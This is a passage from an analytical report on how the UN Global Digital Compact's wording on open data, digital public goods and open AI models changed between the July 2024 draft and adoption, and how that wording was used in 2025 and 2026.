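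Its example from genetics bears more directly on openness. Researchers deposit genetic sequences in public databases that anyone may use, even anonymously. The databases' founders wanted to promote open science, but pharmaceutical companies have used the data to develop and patent products. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement, gives countries a claim to a share of the benefits from their genetic resources, but they cannot easily pursue that claim against anonymous users. Everyone has the same access, but those with laboratories and patent lawyers gain most. This supports the concern Colombia and the G77 had raised about unfair practices. It is more an argument for conditions on use, such as registering users or sharing profits, than for keeping the data secret.

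The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes IT for Change, brought some of these arguments to the co-facilitators' online meeting on 21 May. In *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the coalition welcomed Rev. 1's attention to market power but wanted firmer commitments. It asked for public financing of digital public infrastructure and for flexible intellectual property rules, so that domestic firms could absorb foreign technology and learn to build on it. In later comments for the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, it also called for "do no harm" safeguards in digital public goods, a condition from the 2020 Roadmap that the Compact's drafts had left out.

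The co-facilitators came closest to meeting the objection about computing power with Rev. 2's clause encouraging partnerships on access to compute, but states could encourage these partnerships without paying for any processors. The critique in Bot Populi made a much larger proposal for a public research institution with its own computers for developing AI models, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

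The zero draft included one possible source of money, a global fund for AI that would accept public, private and philanthropic contributions. The EU objected on 1 July that the fund would divert scarce resources from existing programmes. Lynch quotes a confidential American paper that called proposals for new funds "premature". By late July the co-facilitators had dropped the fund from the draft and instead asked Guterres to propose financing options. The UN's advisory body on AI was preparing its own plan for such a fund, and had already cut the proposed starting capital from $1 billion to $100 million.

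## July to September 2024: the final wording, its adoption and its later use

In Rev. 3, dated 11 July 2024, the co-facilitators kept most of the June wording on openness but removed the promise of shared environmental data sets, which had begun in April as a promise of data commons. The UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024) still commits states to "open and accessible data systems", but only for disaster warning and crisis response. That commitment would cover a government sharing river levels to warn people of floods, but not one sharing maps of forest cover.

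The definition of digital public goods changed after that draft.

| Subject | Rev. 3, 11 July | Adopted text, 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| List of digital public goods | 14: software, platforms, data, AI models, standards and content, provided that people can freely use and adapt them | 14: open-source software and open data, AI models, standards and content that respect privacy and other international law and "do no harm" |
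| Commitment to develop them | 17(a): open-source "software, platforms, data, AI systems and standards" | 17(a): open-source software, open data, open AI models and open standards |
| Open data | 40: states will enable "open data initiatives" | 41: no change |
| Open training data | 59: states encourage partnerships that increase access | 60: no change |
| Money for development data | 44(a): aim for a 50 per cent increase | 45(a): "scale up predictable financing" |
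| Money for AI skills | 62: invites Guterres to propose financing options | 63: requests "voluntary" options that take a proposed global fund into account |

### The new definition

Under Rev. 3, a digital public good had to be something people could freely use and adapt. The adopted text drops that wording and instead puts "open" or "open-source" before each item. This changes little for software and data, because "open-source software" and "open data" have settled meanings that include reuse. But "open artificial intelligence models" had no settled meaning in September 2024, so the change removed the only test of openness for AI in the Compact's paragraph.

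The new conditions come almost word for word from Guterres's 2020 Roadmap. The openly licensed program for identifying protesters, which met the definition in every draft from April to July, could now be excluded because of the harm it does. The conditions seem to apply to the whole list, because the verbs "adhere" and "do" are plural and the last item, "open content", is singular.

One difference from the Roadmap is that the adopted text, in the United Nations web copy, refers only to international laws, whereas the Roadmap required digital public goods to comply with "international and domestic laws". If a government banned an open-source app for encrypted messages, the ban could disqualify the app under the Roadmap, at least in that country, but would not by itself do so under the Compact. The change also leaves out national copyright law, which is central to many disputes about training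 data.

The final wording of paragraph 17(a) is clearer than that of the two previous drafts, where "open-source" could have described only software or also the AI systems later in the sentence. States have now committed to develop, disseminate and maintain open AI models, so a health ministry can no longer count a closed diagnostic tool towards this commitment. The change from "systems" to "models" also narrows the commitment, because a government can publish a model without publishing the app that people use to access it. Neither paragraph mentions platforms any longer.

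Paragraph 60 still lists open training data separately from open AI models, which keeps the implication from June that a model can be open while its training data stays closed.

### When the wording changed

The co-facilitators probably rewrote paragraph 14 between 11 July and 27 August, the date on Rev. 4. The evidence is indirect because the United Nations page of drafts stops at Rev. 3. In *Latest on GDC*, a message to an ICANN mailing list, Alexander (2024) shared the 6 September version and called it largely unchanged. Jordan Carter, another list member, had seen a comparison with only two main changes, one on internet shutdowns and one that replaced a single word in 31(f). Justin Fair of the US State Department confirmed that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs since Rev. 4.

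If they were right, Rev. 4 already contained the new definition. Somebody could instead have added it in the last two weeks before the summit, but Fair wrote that most delegations opposed reopening the draft.

Since negotiators were supposed to reopen only contested passages, at least one government had probably objected to paragraphs 14 and 17(a), or to something close to them. The published accounts do not identify any government that did. Veni Markovski's list of contested paragraphs omits paragraph 14, but it covers only those that ICANN was following, which concerned internet governance, shutdowns and follow-up, so the omission does not show that paragraph 14 was uncontested.

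### Two broken silences

Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) names the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those that broke silence with objections on 16 July. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from Germany's domain registry, adds Russia and puts the total at more than ten states. In it, Wolfgang Kleinwächter writes that Western governments disliked the chapters on data governance, AI and follow-up, which proposed new institutions, and wanted more support for the Internet Governance Forum.

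In Rev. 3, states recognised an urgent need for "strengthened international data governance". The adopted version refers instead to "data governance cooperation at all levels", which gives the UN a weaker claim to lead. This change fits the Western complaint about data. The promise on open data in the same chapter did not change.

Outsiders had little chance to follow these talks. The UN technology envoy's office held an online consultation on 22 August, the first since May, but governments were already rewriting the text that participants were commenting on. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), a blog post from the DNS Research Federation, quotes a government official whose only hint about the disputed passages was "most issues of importance to us".

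On 28 August, Rev. 4 reached the mailing list that Veni Markovski also used, and governments had until 3 p.m. the next day to object. Even counting from the date on the draft, they had less than the 72 hours that the General Assembly had required for its own silence procedure in 2020. One early reader noticed "more caution on Digital Public Infrastructure", but the three paragraphs on infrastructure and its safeguards are the same in Rev. 3 and the adopted text, so any extra caution there must have been removed before adoption or added before July.

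The draft again failed to pass the silence procedure. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) attributes the objections to Russia and members of the G77, including India, Eritrea and Iran, and says that they mainly criticised references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. India had praised open-source platforms in April, and nothing in this account suggests a change of position. The co-facilitators then shortened the commitment on shutdowns and changed little else.

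IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) reports that governments also broke silence on 20 paragraphs of the Pact's Declaration on Future Generations in August, and on the Pact itself by early September. With the Pact still unsettled, diplomats had good reason not to reopen a definition of digital public goods.

### From a global fund to voluntary options

The proposed global fund for AI mattered to the argument about openness because a free model has limited use for a university that cannot afford to run it. In Rev. 3, the co-facilitators replaced the fund with an invitation to Guterres to develop "innovative financing options".

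The fund reappears by name in paragraph 63, but only as a recommendation from the UN's advisory body on AI that Guterres should take into account. States now "request" financing options from him instead of inviting them, which makes it harder for him to decline. They also ask him to consult potential contributors and to ensure that the options complement existing UN funds. They added the word "voluntary", so a government can support the whole paragraph without contributing any money.

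Euronews (2024) reported after the summit that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund, which overstates paragraph 63. The same article quotes an adviser in the UN technology envoy's office as saying that a fund might offer training, computing time, models and curated data sets "at lower than market costs". Cheap access differs from open access. If a company donated a year's use of a closed model to a hospital in Malawi, for instance, the hospital would lose access when the year ended. With an open model and some money for computers, it could keep its copy.

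Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* (2024) attacked Rev. 4 for relying on private investors and philanthropy. Its main evidence was that about 5 per cent of the world's population had no mobile broadband coverage in 2023, while another 38 per cent had coverage but did not use it, partly because of the cost. It called for public money instead, perhaps from a tax on large digital platforms. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since copying a model costs far less than building a phone network, but it applies well to the computers needed to run a model.

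### Adoption and dissent

The final draft of the Pact, with the Compact attached, is dated 20 September in the UN General Assembly record. Two days later, as the summit opened, Russia submitted an amendment with Belarus, North Korea and several other states. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) calls this a last-minute attempt to derail adoption. The amendment would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction.

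The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on Russia's amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the whole package without a vote. The count therefore shows how many governments wanted to avoid debating the amendment and does not measure support for open-source AI.

Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the agreement. Russia complained about sovereignty and the way the negotiations had been run, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected the UN's development agenda as a whole. Neither objection was about openness. Since the Compact is not legally binding, dissociation mainly gives a government an answer when others ask why it has not acted on the commitments.

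### Would a downloadable model qualify?

Suppose a company lets anyone download the weights of a model that reads chest X-rays, but the licence forbids commercial use and the company will not say where it obtained the training X-rays.

Under the Compact, the company could plausibly call this an open AI model. Paragraph 14 does not mention licences or training data. The final text also omits the phrase about "freely" using a model, which would have caused the most difficulty because a private clinic that charges patients cannot do so. Privacy remains an obstacle, since the model might fail the condition on international law if the company took the X-rays from hospitals unlawfully. However, outsiders would struggle to find out, and the Compact does not assign anyone to decide.

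The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, published its first definition of open-source AI in October 2024, a month after the summit. The X-ray model does not meet two of the definition's requirements. The first is that users be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, which rules out the ban on commercial use. The second is that developers release the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

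They do not always have to release the data itself. If the company changed its licence, published its code and described in detail how it had collected and labelled the X-rays, it could meet the definition while keeping patients' images private. This compromise was controversial because nobody can check individual images or retrain the same model from a description.

The repaired model would still fail the current Digital Public Goods Standard, which, as Gimpel and Mirón Torres explained, requires open training data. For the model to pass, the company would also have to publish the X-rays under an open licence and show that doing so did not endanger patients' privacy. For medical models, these two requirements can conflict. A ministry that wants an X-ray model it can adapt locally may reasonably prefer the Open Source Initiative's test, while one that needs to audit the data for bias has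 reason to prefer the stricter Standard.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The clearest later use of the wording is in the rules for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the UN forums that the Compact created. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly included open-source software, open data and open AI models among the subjects for discussion. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The list omits the Compact's conditions on privacy and harm. Listing these subjects for discussion is also a weaker commitment than the one in paragraph 17(a), where governments promised to develop open AI models by 2030.

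Guterres answered the request for financing options with a report in 2025 that again proposed a global fund. In New Delhi in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion, thirty times the $100 million that the advisory body had in mind in 2024. Contributions would still be voluntary.

On data, the Compact asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group and encouraged the group to report to the General Assembly by the session that opened in September 2026. The suggested subjects include common principles, data flows and "sharing the benefits of data", but not open data. Colombia and the G77 could use the reference to benefits to pursue their complaint about unfair practices, although a rule on sharing benefits could conflict with ordinary open licences.

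The twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN's older agreement on digital development, ended in December 2025. States used it to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, settling one of the arguments that had held up the Compact. Companies, engineers and campaigners kept a regular UN meeting where they could raise open standards and open AI alongside governments.

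By then the United States had turned against much of the UN framework around the Compact. In March 2025 its delegation rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, three of which label paragraph 17(a), and in September the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Yet the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models. It described them as free for anyone to download and modify, which is close to the test dropped from paragraph 14.

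China published its own plan the same month, in which it supported open-source communities and wider sharing of AI resources and proposed a central role for the UN in governing AI. Both governments therefore favoured open models in 2025, but a Chinese official could cite the Compact in support of them, while an American official was more likely to cite national policy.
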